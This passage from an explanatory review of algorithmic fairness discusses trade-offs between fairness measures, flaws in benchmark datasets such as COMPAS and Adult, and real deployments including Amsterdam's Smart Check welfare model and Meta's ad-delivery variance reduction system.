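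Speicher and colleagues prove a general version of this. They compare two models at a given level of accuracy, one that minimises overall inequality and one that minimises only inequality between groups. If the two differ in between-group inequality, the second has more inequality within groups and more overall.

A test on the COMPAS data used a training constraint that narrows the gap in false negative rates between white and other defendants. As the constraint was tightened, inequality among white defendants rose almost steadily, and overall inequality also rose over part of the range. Before any constraint was applied, the between-group part of overall inequality was tiny. For logistic regression, it never exceeded about 0.01 at any threshold, while overall inequality reached nearly 0.6.

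Differences between groups can matter even though their share of the index is small, because the index treats a gap between races like any other inequality. Its values also depend on the benefit scores, which count an undeserved loan as worth twice as much as a deserved one, but the mathematics does not require that ratio. The index can still reveal a loss that group averages hide. The net total compares only averages between groups, and when the base rates are equal it is zero however unequally a classifier treats people within each group.

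### Similar people, different decisions

Individual fairness is the principle that similar people should receive similar decisions. Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, review the ways in which it conflicts with fairness between groups. The usual formal version is

difference between two people's decisions ≤ L × difference between the two people

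where L is a fixed number, and the second difference leaves out protected attributes. If a model's predictions differ between groups, a correction that makes them independent of group must use group membership, and two people who are otherwise alike can then get different decisions.

In the invented population, a person in Group A with a score of 0.8 has a 68% chance of being flagged after the correction, while a person in Group B with the same score is certain to be flagged. Using one rule for everyone would treat these two people alike but leave the 30-point gap in true positive rates. Much depends on which people count as similar. If a score understates one group's abilities, two people with equal scores are not alike, and treating them alike repeats the score's error.

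The decision a person receives can also depend on chance alone. If an organisation ran the equalised-odds lottery twice on the same 200 people, about 34 of them would get a different decision the second time, 22 in Group A and 12 in Group B. The expected error rates, predictive values and net total would be the same in both runs. Speicher and colleagues' index would not reflect the difference either, since by design it does not depend on who receives each benefit.

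Ordinary models have a milder form of the same problem. Equally accurate models can be wrong about different people, so whether someone gets a loan may depend on which model the lender happened to train. Removing the lottery from a fairness method does not fix this. A lender can at least publish the odds of a lottery, but an applicant cannot know that another equally good model would have approved the loan.

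### Two fair lenders in an unfair market

Most people who need a loan can apply to more than one lender. In *Fairness under Competition*, Gradwohl, Shapira and Tennenholtz (2025) ask whether a market is fair when each of its lenders is fair. They call a market fair if people who would repay are equally likely to get at least one offer, whichever group they belong to.

In one of their examples, two lenders each have plenty of data on one group and build separate models for it. Neither has enough data on the second group, so both buy the same model from another company. Suppose every model wrongly refuses 20% of the people who would repay. Each lender then satisfies equal opportunity exactly. In the first group the lenders' mistakes are unrelated, so both refuse the same good applicant only 4% of the time, and 96% of good applicants get an offer. In the second group both lenders wrongly refuse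 the same people, so only 80% of good applicants get an offer.

For two lenders with false negative rates β₁ and β₂, the gap is

√[β₁(1 − β₁)] × √[β₂(1 − β₂)] × |ρ₀ − ρ₁|

where ρ₀ and ρ₁ are the correlations between the lenders' decisions about good applicants in each group. Better models reduce the largest possible gap. A gap also appears if the lenders' mistakes are unrelated but one group's members can apply to fewer lenders. With the same 20% error rate, if everyone in one group can apply to both lenders but half of the other group can apply to only one, the gap is 8 points.

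Making each lender fair can also create a gap where there was none. In another of their examples, two lenders each refuse 10% of good applicants in one group, always the same people. Each refuses 20% in the other group, but only 10% are refused by both, so the market is fair even though neither lender is. Each lender then lowers its rate in the second group to 10% by reversing half of its refusals of good applicants at random. If the lenders draw separately, the share of good applicants in the second group with no offer falls to 2.5%, which leaves a 7.5-point gap between the groups. No good applicant has lost an offer, so the gap comes entirely from the second group doing better.

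Their other example is much worse for the people involved. One lender serves both groups, while a second, which makes no mistakes, serves only one of them. The first lender makes no mistakes with the group that depends on it but wrongly refuses 20% of good applicants in the other. To equalise its rates, it starts refusing 20% of good applicants in the group that depends on it, and they have nowhere else to go. The other group gains nothing, because the second lender was already offering its good applicants loans. Auditing one lender in isolation caused this levelling down, and calculating the net total for each lender separately would not reveal it.

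Gradwohl and colleagues simulated such markets with about 890,000 loans from Lending Club, treating people with and without a mortgage as the two groups because the public data contain no demographic information. They used two models to represent competing lenders and adjusted each for equal opportunity with Fairlearn. When both lenders served everyone and each had 300 training examples, the market gap widened after the adjustment in more than three-quarters of the runs. With 100,000 examples, it widened in between 16% and 30% of runs, depending on how the lenders' models and data differed. In a fourth experiment, where one lender served only people with mortgages, the effect disappeared with 100,000 examples.

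These percentages include any increase, however small. In the one run that Gradwohl and colleagues describe in detail, the market gap rose from 0.02 points to 0.44, while the two lenders' own gaps fell from 0.6 to 0.4 and from 3.4 to 1.0. The experiments show that fair lenders can make a market less fair with ordinary models and real loan records, but they don't show that the increase in unfairness would be large.

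## Weaknesses of the benchmark datasets

Most experiments on fairness interventions reuse a few public tabular datasets. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) identified 226 datasets in 558 research articles from 2014 to mid-2021. Adult appeared in 118 articles, COMPAS in 81 and German Credit in 35, while more than 100 datasets appeared only once. Fabris and colleagues think these three became standard because influential early papers used them and later researchers followed.

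| Dataset | Records | Period | Outcome | Groups usually compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 7,214 | 2013–2014, with arrests to March 2016 | New arrest within two years | Race, sex |
| Adult | 48,842 | 1994 | Income above $50,000 | Sex, race |
| German Credit | 1,000 | 1973–1975 | Loan repaid as agreed | Age, sex |
| Bank Marketing | 45,211 | 2008–2010 | Customer opened a deposit account | Age |
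| MEPS, a survey of medical care | 15,830 in one common version | 2015 | High use of medical care | Race |
| folktables, from an American census survey | 0.6 to 2.3 million per task | 2014–2018 | Income, public health insurance, moving house, employment or commuting time | Race, sex, age |

### COMPAS and the meaning of a new arrest

The COMPAS file that most researchers use contains a processing error. ProPublica had arrest records up to the end of March 2016 and wanted two years of follow-up for each person. It should have left out everyone screened after 1 April 2014, but it kept those who had a new arrest. Barenstein found that this added 998 reoffenders and raised the reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Everyone in the file screened after 1 April 2014 is a reoffender, so a model given the screening date can use it to identify them.

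The data error barely affects the false positive and false negative rates, because the false positive rate depends only on non-reoffenders and the extra reoffenders had received medium or high scores about as often as the others (62% and 63%). But removing the extra people lowers PPV from 63% to 55% for black defendants and from 59% to 49% for white defendants. Calculated from Barenstein's rounded figures, the net total rises from 0.0263 to about 0.028. Unequal error rates still contribute about 0.0147, while unequal predictive values contribute about 0.013, up from 0.0116. The data error matters a lot for estimating how often people reoffend, but it hardly changes how the unfairness divides between the two kinds of violation.

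A harder problem is that the file records arrests, not crimes. Bao, Zhou and colleagues, in *It's COMPASlicated*, argue that the difference between the two varies with race, because police do not treat every neighborhood alike. They cite Fogliato and colleagues, who found such differences even in arrests for violent crime, which others had proposed as an unbiased measure. Criminal history, an important input to these models, has the same flaw.

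Suppose, for example, that 200 of the 1,488 white defendants with no new arrest had reoffended, and that their scores were like those of the white reoffenders whom the police arrested. Suppose also that the police missed no black reoffenders. The police would then have missed about one in six white reoffenders. PPV for white defendants would be 71% instead of 59%, higher than the 63% for black defendants. The gap in false positive rates would be 26 points instead of 21. Unequal error rates would contribute 0.0167 to the net total, and unequal predictive values would contribute −0.0082.

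The effect of an intervention would change too. With the recorded arrests, narrowing the gaps in error rates tends to widen the gaps in predictive values, because all the gaps have the same sign. In the hypothetical case the signs differ, so narrowing the error-rate gaps would at first narrow the predictive-value gaps too, and the gross total would fall. Nobody knows the real figures. Police may also have missed black reoffenders, and some arrests may have been wrongful. Bao and colleagues mention that other fields supplement arrest records with people's own reports of reoffending, but ProPublica's file has no such reports.

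Bao and colleagues point out that the COMPAS score informs decisions before trial, but the two-year window for rearrests also includes arrests after the case has closed. They also note that nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have reoffended if released. According to Fabris and colleagues, the dataset does not clearly indicate who was detained.

### German Credit and small samples

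German Credit contains 1,000 loans from a bank in southern Germany. *South German Credit* (UCI Machine Learning Repository, 2019), a corrected release, reports severe coding errors in the original. The variable that researchers read as sex combines sex with marital status, and it has a single code for both unmarried men and women who are or have been married, so nobody can recover the applicant's sex. The statistician Ulrike Grömping documented this in 2019, but Fabris and colleagues found later papers that still compared men with women, though both groups were mixed. Elzayn and Goldin compared age groups, so the error doesn't affect their results.

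German Credit includes only people who got a loan, and its 300 bad loans make up a larger share of the records than bad loans did of the bank's lending. Oversampling bad loans changes the base rates and predictive values, but not the error rates if the bad loans in the file are typical of the bank's. A gap in positive predictive value measured on German Credit is therefore not the gap the bank would have seen.

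The file is also too small to measure modest changes. Suppose a researcher keeps 300 records for testing, including 60 from the smaller age group, and 20 of those 60 are bad loans. If the model catches 10 of the 20, its true positive rate for that group could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. The test could not reliably detect an intervention that narrowed the gap in true positive rates by 5 points and widened the PPV gap by the same amount. The accounting identity holds even in a small sample, so a chart of the net total could look tidy even if the split between error rates and calibration were mostly due to chance.

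### Adult and its income cut-off

Adult comes from the US Current Population Survey of 1994. Its task has little practical use, since few organisations need to guess whether someone earns more than $50,000. Ding, Hardt and colleagues showed in *Retiring Adult* that the choice of $50,000 also affects the results. The median income was $26,000, and only about 24% of people earned more than the cut-off. The share was 12% among black people and 11% among women, so a model can be right about most women by predicting a low income for nearly all of them. Logistic regression had an accuracy of 92.7% for women and 91.4% for black people, compared with 85% overall. This is the opposite of the common pattern, in which models are often less accurate for disadvantaged groups.

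Ding and colleagues rebuilt the Adult dataset from the original survey records, which give people's actual incomes, and varied the income cut-off from $6,000 to $70,000. They trained a gradient boosting model at each cut-off and applied three interventions. Enforcing demographic parity or equal opportunity reduced accuracy much more with a cut-off near $25,000 than with one near Adult's $50,000. Experiments on Adult are therefore likely to understate how much accuracy an intervention loses, and so how much it adds to the net total.

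The income cut-off also affects where the unfairness goes. When Ding and colleagues used exponentiated gradient to enforce demographic parity, the violation of equal opportunity grew steadily as they raised the cut-off. A different cut-off in 1996, when the dataset first appeared, would have changed how much unfairness this method seems to move.

### Bank Marketing and MEPS

The outcome in Bank Marketing is reliable, but one of the inputs is the length of the sales call, which a bank doesn't know until the customer has accepted or declined the offer. A study that keeps this input gets a better Brier score than a bank could in practice, and therefore a smaller net total.

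In the version of MEPS that fairness researchers use, the outcome is how often a person used medical care. People who need care but can't get it count as low users, so the label may understate need more in one group than in another. The raw file also contains the visit counts that define the outcome, and Narla had to leave them out of the inputs because they would reveal the label.

### Splits and analysts' choices

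Researchers usually train a model on one part of a dataset and test it on the rest. *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning* (Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2018) tested how much the choice of split matters. The researchers ran four fairness methods and several ordinary models on ten random splits of each of five datasets: Adult, German Credit, two versions of COMPAS, and 118 firefighters' promotion exams. Each split used two-thirds of the records for training. Each method's results varied widely between splits, and no method was both fairest and most accurate on every dataset. When they compared men and women in Adult, one method looked like the best compromise between fairness and accuracy on average, but its ratio of selection rates varied so much that they doubted whether to recommend it. Their German Credit results are also unreliable for another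 reason, because they compare men and women.

They also found direct evidence of replacement. On Adult, every method showed a trade-off between the true positive rate and the false omission rate, and different methods ended up at different points along it. Yet they advised later researchers to report error rates and selection rates, because most other measures rose and fell with one or the other. This advice leaves out predictive values, so a researcher who followed it would miss violations that an intervention had moved from error rates to calibration.

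Results also depend on how researchers prepare the data. Friedler and colleagues found that one pre-processing method, used with a support vector machine (a standard type of classifier), was more accurate when they recorded race as two categories instead of several. The COMPAS sample also differs between studies, with 7,214 people in ProPublica's main analysis, 6,172 in Narla's, and 6,167 in Friedler and colleagues'. *FairPrep* (2019) attributes much of the variation in earlier results to researchers not tuning their models' settings, and finds that the method of cleaning the data can change how well an intervention works. *FFB* (2023), a benchmark of in-processing methods, also reports that results are sensitive to small differences in how the data is prepared and split.

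*Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) makes the more radical claim that much of the unfairness in such experiments comes from chance differences between models. Each group's error rates varied widely between models trained on different samples of the same data. When many models were combined into one, the gap in false positive rates on COMPAS was only 1.8 to 3 points, and accuracy was as good as the best published results. The method also leaves people unclassified when the models' predictions for them conflict, which may exclude many of the hardest cases from these results.

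This can't explain all of the COMPAS gap. False positive rates still differed by 19 points in Jiang and Dobriban's average over 50 repetitions, and by 21 points for Northpointe's single fixed score. But it is a good reason to distrust any comparison that trains one model before an intervention and one after it, because the second model would probably have had different gaps even if the researcher had changed only the sample.

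### Attempts at repair

Ding and colleagues created the folktables datasets to replace Adult. The data come from the American Community Survey, which about 3.5 million households receive each year and must answer by law. The samples are so large that chance hardly affects the results for large groups. The datasets cover every state and five years, so researchers can check whether a result holds in other places and years.

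Fairness results from one state often don't hold in another. When Ding and colleagues used group thresholds to equalise selection rates for black and white people in the income task, accuracy fell by less than one point in some states and by nearly five in others. A model that met demographic parity in one state could fail it in another. Gaps between groups were stable from 2014 to 2018, even though accuracy declined slightly. Larger and more recent data did not remove the gaps. The gap in true positive rates between white and black people was 11.5 points in the rebuilt 1994 data and 14.8 points in the 2018 data, which have 32 times as many records.

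The new tasks also have limits. Gradient boosting predicts who has moved house with 75.7% accuracy, while giving everyone the same answer is 73.6% accurate. A model that gives almost everyone the same prediction has small error-rate gaps between groups, which probably explains why Cruz and Hardt found that equalising error rates reduced accuracy so little on this task. The income task keeps the $50,000 cut-off, though 37% of the people in the 2018 data earned more. All the data are American, and no organisation makes decisions from these labels.

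*Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) presents FairGround, a collection of 44 datasets with software that prepares each one the same way every time. The datasets have between 118 and 3.2 million records, and nearly 60% are from the United States. Combining them with different protected attributes gives 136 scenarios. Simson and colleagues ran seven fairness methods and ordinary logistic regression on every scenario with five data splits, producing 5,440 models.

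Many of the interventions changed the measures of fairness and performance by no more than 0.01. When an intervention had a larger effect, fairness often improved while predictions got worse. The ranking of the methods changed from one scenario to another. Simson and colleagues also trained models to predict an intervention's effect from the properties of the dataset. For most methods, it mattered how well the other inputs predicted a person's group. Differences in base rates mattered a lot for some methods and very little for others.

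FairGround therefore supports the finding that gains in fairness often reduce accuracy. It doesn't test whether unfairness moves to calibration, because Simson and colleagues measured gaps in selection rates and error rates but not in predictive values. Measuring PPV and FOR in the same runs would test this much better than another experiment on COMPAS.

### Which findings depend on the weak datasets

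The impossibility theorems and the accounting identity don't depend on any dataset, though when researchers apply them to real records, the results describe the recorded outcomes. Cruz and Hardt's result for group thresholds is also fairly secure, since ten of their eleven scenarios use folktables. Ding and colleagues, including Hardt, had already conjectured that no method would beat thresholds on these data.

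The finding that equalised odds widens gaps in predictive values does not depend on COMPAS either. Jiang and Dobriban also found it in the census income data, and Purdy and Glass found a smaller change in Oregon's child-welfare tool. How much unfairness moves in any real court is still unknown, because missed arrests could reverse the sign of the PPV gap, as the hypothetical case above shows.

All four datasets in Elzayn and Goldin's experiments have defects. The directions of change that follow from the identity would be the same on any data, but the sizes of the changes, and how they are divided among the gaps, may not hold on other datasets.

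The claim that fairness requires almost no loss of accuracy is much more vulnerable to these weaknesses. Islam and colleagues got their best result on COMPAS, where a new split of the data could easily erase the small gain in accuracy. Their smaller improvement on Adult might disappear with a lower income cut-off. Rodolfa and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with data from real agencies that had a limited number of places to fill, so the claim has better support in that setting.

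Chen and colleagues' counts of which groups gain and lose also depend heavily on the three most popular datasets. Tasks that use the same dataset share its defects, so the counts are weaker evidence than the same number of independent tests. The comparison of language models with conventional methods has the same weakness. In addition, Adult and COMPAS have been public for years, so the language models may have seen the records, with their outcomes, during training.

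## What happened in systems used on real people

Evidence on fairness interventions comes more often from benchmark experiments, where nobody acts on the predictions, than from working systems. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment service, notes that little is known about how such systems behave inside the organisations that use them. Two interventions in live systems are well documented, one in a welfare model in Amsterdam and one in Meta's ad delivery. A third study tested six corrections on a Canadian college's student records, without affecting any student.

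### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Caseworkers in Amsterdam review every application for welfare and pass the suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records and visit people at home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to do the first screening, because it wanted to run fewer investigations and find errors in a larger share of them. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the city's careful approach after a national scandal in which the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud.

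The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out nationality, sex and age. It learned from 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, designed its own tests of the model. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so city staff ran the tests and sent the newsroom totals for each group.

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and its experts rechecked the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. The table shows the results for the original model. The base rates, true positive rates and false omission rates are calculated from figures that Lighthouse Reports published.

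| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (applications worth investigating) | 47% | 60% |
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| True positive rate | 44% | 59% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | 60.4% | 66.7% |
| False omission rate (FOR) | 40% | 52% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |

As with COMPAS, all the gaps are in the same direction. Narrowing the error-rate gaps without improving the predictions therefore had to widen the combined weighted gaps in positive predictive value (PPV) and false omission rate (FOR).

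The city chose to equalise the measure in the last row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This measure depends on the base rate. If the city had brought it to 15% in both groups, the false positive rate would still have been 28% for Dutch applicants and 37% for non-Dutch ones, because a smaller share of non-Dutch applications had nothing wrong with them.

The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality, so the city reweighted the training data by Western and non-Western nationality. Afterwards the two groups were nearly equal on the city's measure. But flags on Dutch applicants had already been wrong more often, and Lighthouse Reports found that this gap grew substantially. The gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not tried to correct, also grew.

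Lighthouse Reports says that reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another, but that need not happen if the predictions improve.

### Why the bias reversed in the pilot

According to the *Researchworthiness* entry in the city's public Algorithm Register, Smart Check treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics. In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the reweighted model. It wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. In the first test, the original model had wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. The pilot also led to more investigations, which were about as likely to find a problem as those caseworkers had started. The city stopped the project in November 2023, after spending about €500,000 on it.

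Reweighting cannot explain the whole reversal. The city used the same model in the pilot that had treated the nationality groups almost equally in earlier tests, so something else must have contributed, such as a change in the applicants, a change in how staff judged their applications, or chance. The reversal between men and women supports this, because the city had not corrected for sex and reweighting had left the bias against men in place.

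Reweighting may still have made the result worse for Dutch applicants, since it had already shifted flags toward them. Running the original model on the pilot's applications too would show whether it did. Lighthouse Reports obtained counts for both versions of the model and for both sets of applications, but it compared the reweighted model in the pilot with the original model in the first test, which combines the effect of reweighting with the effect of everything else that changed.

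A lower base rate in the pilot than in the training data would not explain the reversal by itself. If only 10% of each group in the pilot had a real problem, and the false positive rates were the 28% and 37% from the example above, the model would have wrongly flagged 25% of Dutch applicants and 33% of non-Dutch ones, but it actually wrongly flagged a larger share of Dutch applicants. The training data help explain why the model flagged too many people overall, because more than half of the training cases were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold would easily have fixed that problem, but not the new bias.

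The sample was also small. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would be 18.3%. The margin of error for that 3.3-point difference is about 3.6 points, so chance could have produced it. A trial would need about 4,000 applicants to be likely to detect a difference of that size.

The data are also in doubt. The city admitted that deciding which applications were worth investigating involved subjective judgment, and it could not reproduce its original split between training and test data. The totals after reweighting also differ somewhat from those in the city's bias report.

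Amsterdam went back to screening by caseworkers. By the city's own analysis, they too wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

### Meta's Variance Reduction System

In 2022 Meta settled a US Department of Justice case about discrimination in housing ads and agreed to build a system that brings the mix of people who see an ad closer to the mix of people who could have seen it. Outsiders could run the same ad with and without this system, so Meta's case has a comparison that Amsterdam's lacks.

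Meta chooses which ad to show a user through an auction. Each ad's value is the advertiser's bid, multiplied by the estimated chance that the user will respond, plus a score for the ad's quality. The Variance Reduction System checks who has seen the ad so far and raises or lowers the bid for the next user. Its target is a measure called variance:

variance = ½ × Σ |group's share of eligible audience − group's share of the ad's impressions|

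An impression is one showing of an ad, and each group's share of the eligible audience is weighted by how many ads of any kind each person sees. If men and women each make up half of the eligible audience and men receive 40% of the impressions, the variance is 10%. The settlement requires a variance of 10% or less by sex for 91.7% of housing ads with at least 1,000 impressions, and by estimated race for 81% of them.

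For *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025), Imana, Shen and colleagues ran 36 pairs of identical ads for products such as hair care, golf and university courses. They labelled one ad in each pair as a housing ad, which switches on the mitigation system. Each ad ran for a day on a $20 budget, with an audience balanced by race and sex.

In all 18 pairs that tested variance by race, it was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. In 15 of the other 18 pairs, variance by sex was already below 5% without the system. But ads with the system reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching each person cost the advertiser 12.0% more. For the hair product, the number of people reached fell in both groups in four of six comparisons, which is levelling down.

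The baseline makes the fall in variance look somewhat more certain than it is. Meta does not publish the eligible shares, so Imana and colleagues estimated them by averaging the audiences of the ads with the system switched on. Those ads are bound to be fairly close to their own average. Still, the system brought ads with very different audiences to a similar racial mix, so it clearly had an effect. The baseline does not affect the figures for reach and cost.

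The settlement's measure allowed this loss because it depends only on each group's share of the impressions. An ad's variance stays the same if it reaches half as many people in every group. The measure also counts impressions instead of people. Imana and colleagues point out that showing an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced if the eligible audience were half men and half women. The outside reviewer who checks Meta's compliance receives no information about costs.

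The rule also counts every ad equally, whether it has 1,000 impressions or a million, and it allows 19% of ads to exceed the limit for race. Imana and colleagues calculated that in a sample of 32,867 political ads, the largest 19% had 79% of all impressions. Meta could therefore meet the target while leaving most impressions uncorrected, though there is no evidence that it chooses to leave the largest ads uncorrected.

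Imana and colleagues avoided much of the loss by instead splitting the $20 into four $5 campaigns, for black men, black women, white men and white women. In the great majority of comparisons, these campaigns reached more people in each group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost per person. Advertisers often don't know the race or sex of their audience, but Meta already estimates race for its own system and could split advertisers' budgets for them.

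Meta has also voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, where it has had less effect. The audience for the hair-product ad was 60–65% black without the system, 55–60% with a job or credit label, and 43–44% with the housing label.

Nobody recorded which users would have benefited from an ad, so error rates and predictive values can't be compared, and Elzayn and Goldin's identity doesn't apply. The intervention made the audience more balanced but worsened reach and price, which the settlement does not cover.

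### Six corrections to a student early-warning model

Many colleges buy software that predicts which students will not finish their programme, so that advisers can contact them early. The seller usually controls the model, so the college can only adjust its outputs. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested six such adjustments on the records of 42,138 students at a college in Ontario. They could not use the seller's model, so they trained a similar one on the college's data and treated it as if they could not see inside it.

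The table compares domestic students (first) with international students (second). McConvey and colleagues count a prediction of success as positive, but here an at-risk flag counts as positive, as in the earlier examples. The true positive rate is therefore the share of non-finishers whom the model flagged.

| Correction | Share flagged | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
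| None | 24% / 8% | 56% / 44% | 8% / 2% |
| GetFair: one tuned threshold for everyone | 21% / 8% | 50% / 44% | 5% / 2% |
| Decoupled classifiers: recalibration by group | 24% / 8% | 56% / 44% | 8% / 2% |
| Reject-option rule | 29% / 8% | 62% / 42% | 12% / 2% |
| MBS: reversal of predictions with high bias scores | 24% / 9% | 56% / 45% | 8% / 2% |
| Bias mitigation: replacement of predictions that seem to depend on group | 24% / 4% | 56% / 23% | 8% / 1% |
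| Group thresholds set to flag half of each group | 53% / 56% | 84% / 91% | 37% / 50% |

The reject-option rule and the bias-mitigation method both widened the gap in flag rates. As the researchers implemented them, both methods treat the smallest group as disadvantaged and change some of its predictions to success. That group was international students, for whom the model already predicted success more often. The bias-mitigation method removed the flag from about half of the flagged international students, and the share of struggling international students who were flagged fell from 44% to 23%.

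McConvey and colleagues describe these methods as helping a group that was already better off. But a prediction of success helps a student only if being flagged as at risk is a burden. If a flag brings useful advice, international students were worse off from the start, since the model found fewer of the ones who needed help.

When the researchers instead treated the group with fewer predictions of success as disadvantaged, the reject-option rule narrowed the gap in flag rates from 16 to 8.6 points, but it found only 50% of struggling domestic students, down from 56%. The bias-mitigation method made no changes.

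Only the group thresholds brought the flag rates close together, and they flagged about half of all students. The college's advisers can contact between 8% and 25% of students. With 3,000 new students and 15 advisers, each adviser would have about 100 students to contact in the first weeks of term. The caseload is this high because the researchers chose a 50% target. The uncorrected model flagged about 18% of students, and a college could flag 18% of each group without adding to the advisers' work.

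McConvey and colleagues did not report predictive values, but they can be calculated from the published rates. Before any correction, 79% of flagged domestic students and 81% of flagged international students did not finish. With the group thresholds, the figures were 54% and 25%. Equalising the flag rates widened the gap in positive predictive value from 2 points to 29.

One method, MBS, narrowed the measured gaps between men and women while finding fewer struggling students of both sexes. When it corrected for sex, the gap in correct predictions for successful students fell from 3.5 points to 0.3, and the gaps in flag rates and in the detection of struggling students also narrowed. But the share of struggling women whom the model flagged fell from 44% to 16%, and the share of struggling men from 59% to 27%. The model flagged fewer than 4% of women and 9% of men, so advisers would have had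 time to spare while more students went without help.

The exact rates come from a substitute model at one college, and McConvey and colleagues do not expect them to carry over to other systems. The recorded outcomes have problems too. The college counts a transfer to another institution as a failure, and some students may have finished because an earlier warning brought them help.

### What field cases can and cannot establish

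A benchmark experiment usually tests a model on people drawn from the same dataset as its training data. Amsterdam's model had to work on later applicants, in a process where flags had consequences. Benchmarks also leave out advertisers who pay more for each viewer and advisers with full caseloads. Field cases can reveal these effects and let researchers measure the existing process that a model would replace.

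Systems used on real people give much weaker evidence about causes. Amsterdam did not randomly assign applicants to the original model, the reweighted model or a caseworker. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, while the Pulitzer Center describes a person reviewing the same applications. Without a clear comparison group, nobody can tell how a caseworker or the original model would have treated the 1,600 people in the pilot.

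Another difficulty is that investigators looked closely only at the people selected for investigation. For everyone else, the recorded outcome was that a caseworker saw no need for one. Errors among these people stay hidden, so the true positive rate, false positive rate and false omission rate are all uncertain. Positive predictive value and the share of a group that the model wrongly flags require outcomes only for the investigated cases. The city could therefore check its chosen measure in a live pilot, but not the full sum of unfairness.

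Investigating a random sample of unflagged applicants would fill the gap. It would also send investigators into the homes of people nobody suspects, which is the harm Smart Check was supposed to reduce.

### Narayanan's objection

Narayanan, a computer scientist who co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning, argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025) that we can learn little from a model's statistical properties about what happens to people. He sees fairness as a property of the whole decision process, including the staff, the rules and the chance to appeal, so better data would not satisfy him.

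When Kentucky introduced a risk score for defendants, white defendants benefited more than black defendants. A study by Stevenson found that the score was no more biased than the judges had been. Judges in mostly white rural counties eased their bail decisions more than judges elsewhere, but black and white defendants in the same county saw similar increases in release.

Suppose the release rate rises by 10 percentage points in rural counties for defendants of both races, and stays the same in cities. If 80% of white defendants and 20% of black defendants live in rural counties, the release rate rises by 8 points for white defendants and 2 points for black defendants. Auditors could not predict this difference by examining the score alone.

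According to the Algorithm Register, one employee checked each Smart Check flag, another investigated, and a third decided on the application. The model's false positive rate therefore doesn't measure how often the city wrongly refused welfare.

Narayanan argues that some systems would be wrong even without any gap between groups. Someone who objects to detaining people for crimes they have not committed would still object if COMPAS had equal error rates for black and white defendants. Hiring software companies advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of no independent audit of whether these products predict job performance. Even a tool that scored applicants at random would have equal selection rates and error rates across groups.

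The best reply is to use the statistics to find problems and to apply them to more of the process. Narayanan accepts part of this, and the textbook treats fairness measures as diagnostics that should never be used as constraints. Amsterdam discovered its caseworkers' bias by applying the same measure to them as to the model. Imana and colleagues found the loss of reach by counting people instead of impressions. Researchers can also calculate error rates for final decisions, which would have shown the difference between Kentucky's counties.

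The objection is also weaker when a model's decisions take effect without human review. Meta's auction decides who sees an ad, so a statistic about its output describes what happened to users. Narayanan lists Meta's system as one of the few cases where a company at least partly fixed a discriminatory algorithm, while pointing readers to the evaluation by Imana and colleagues.

Whether a system should exist is a separate question. A council of welfare recipients and advocates told Amsterdam in 2022 to abandon Smart Check, partly because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city, asked why the city did not build a model to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.
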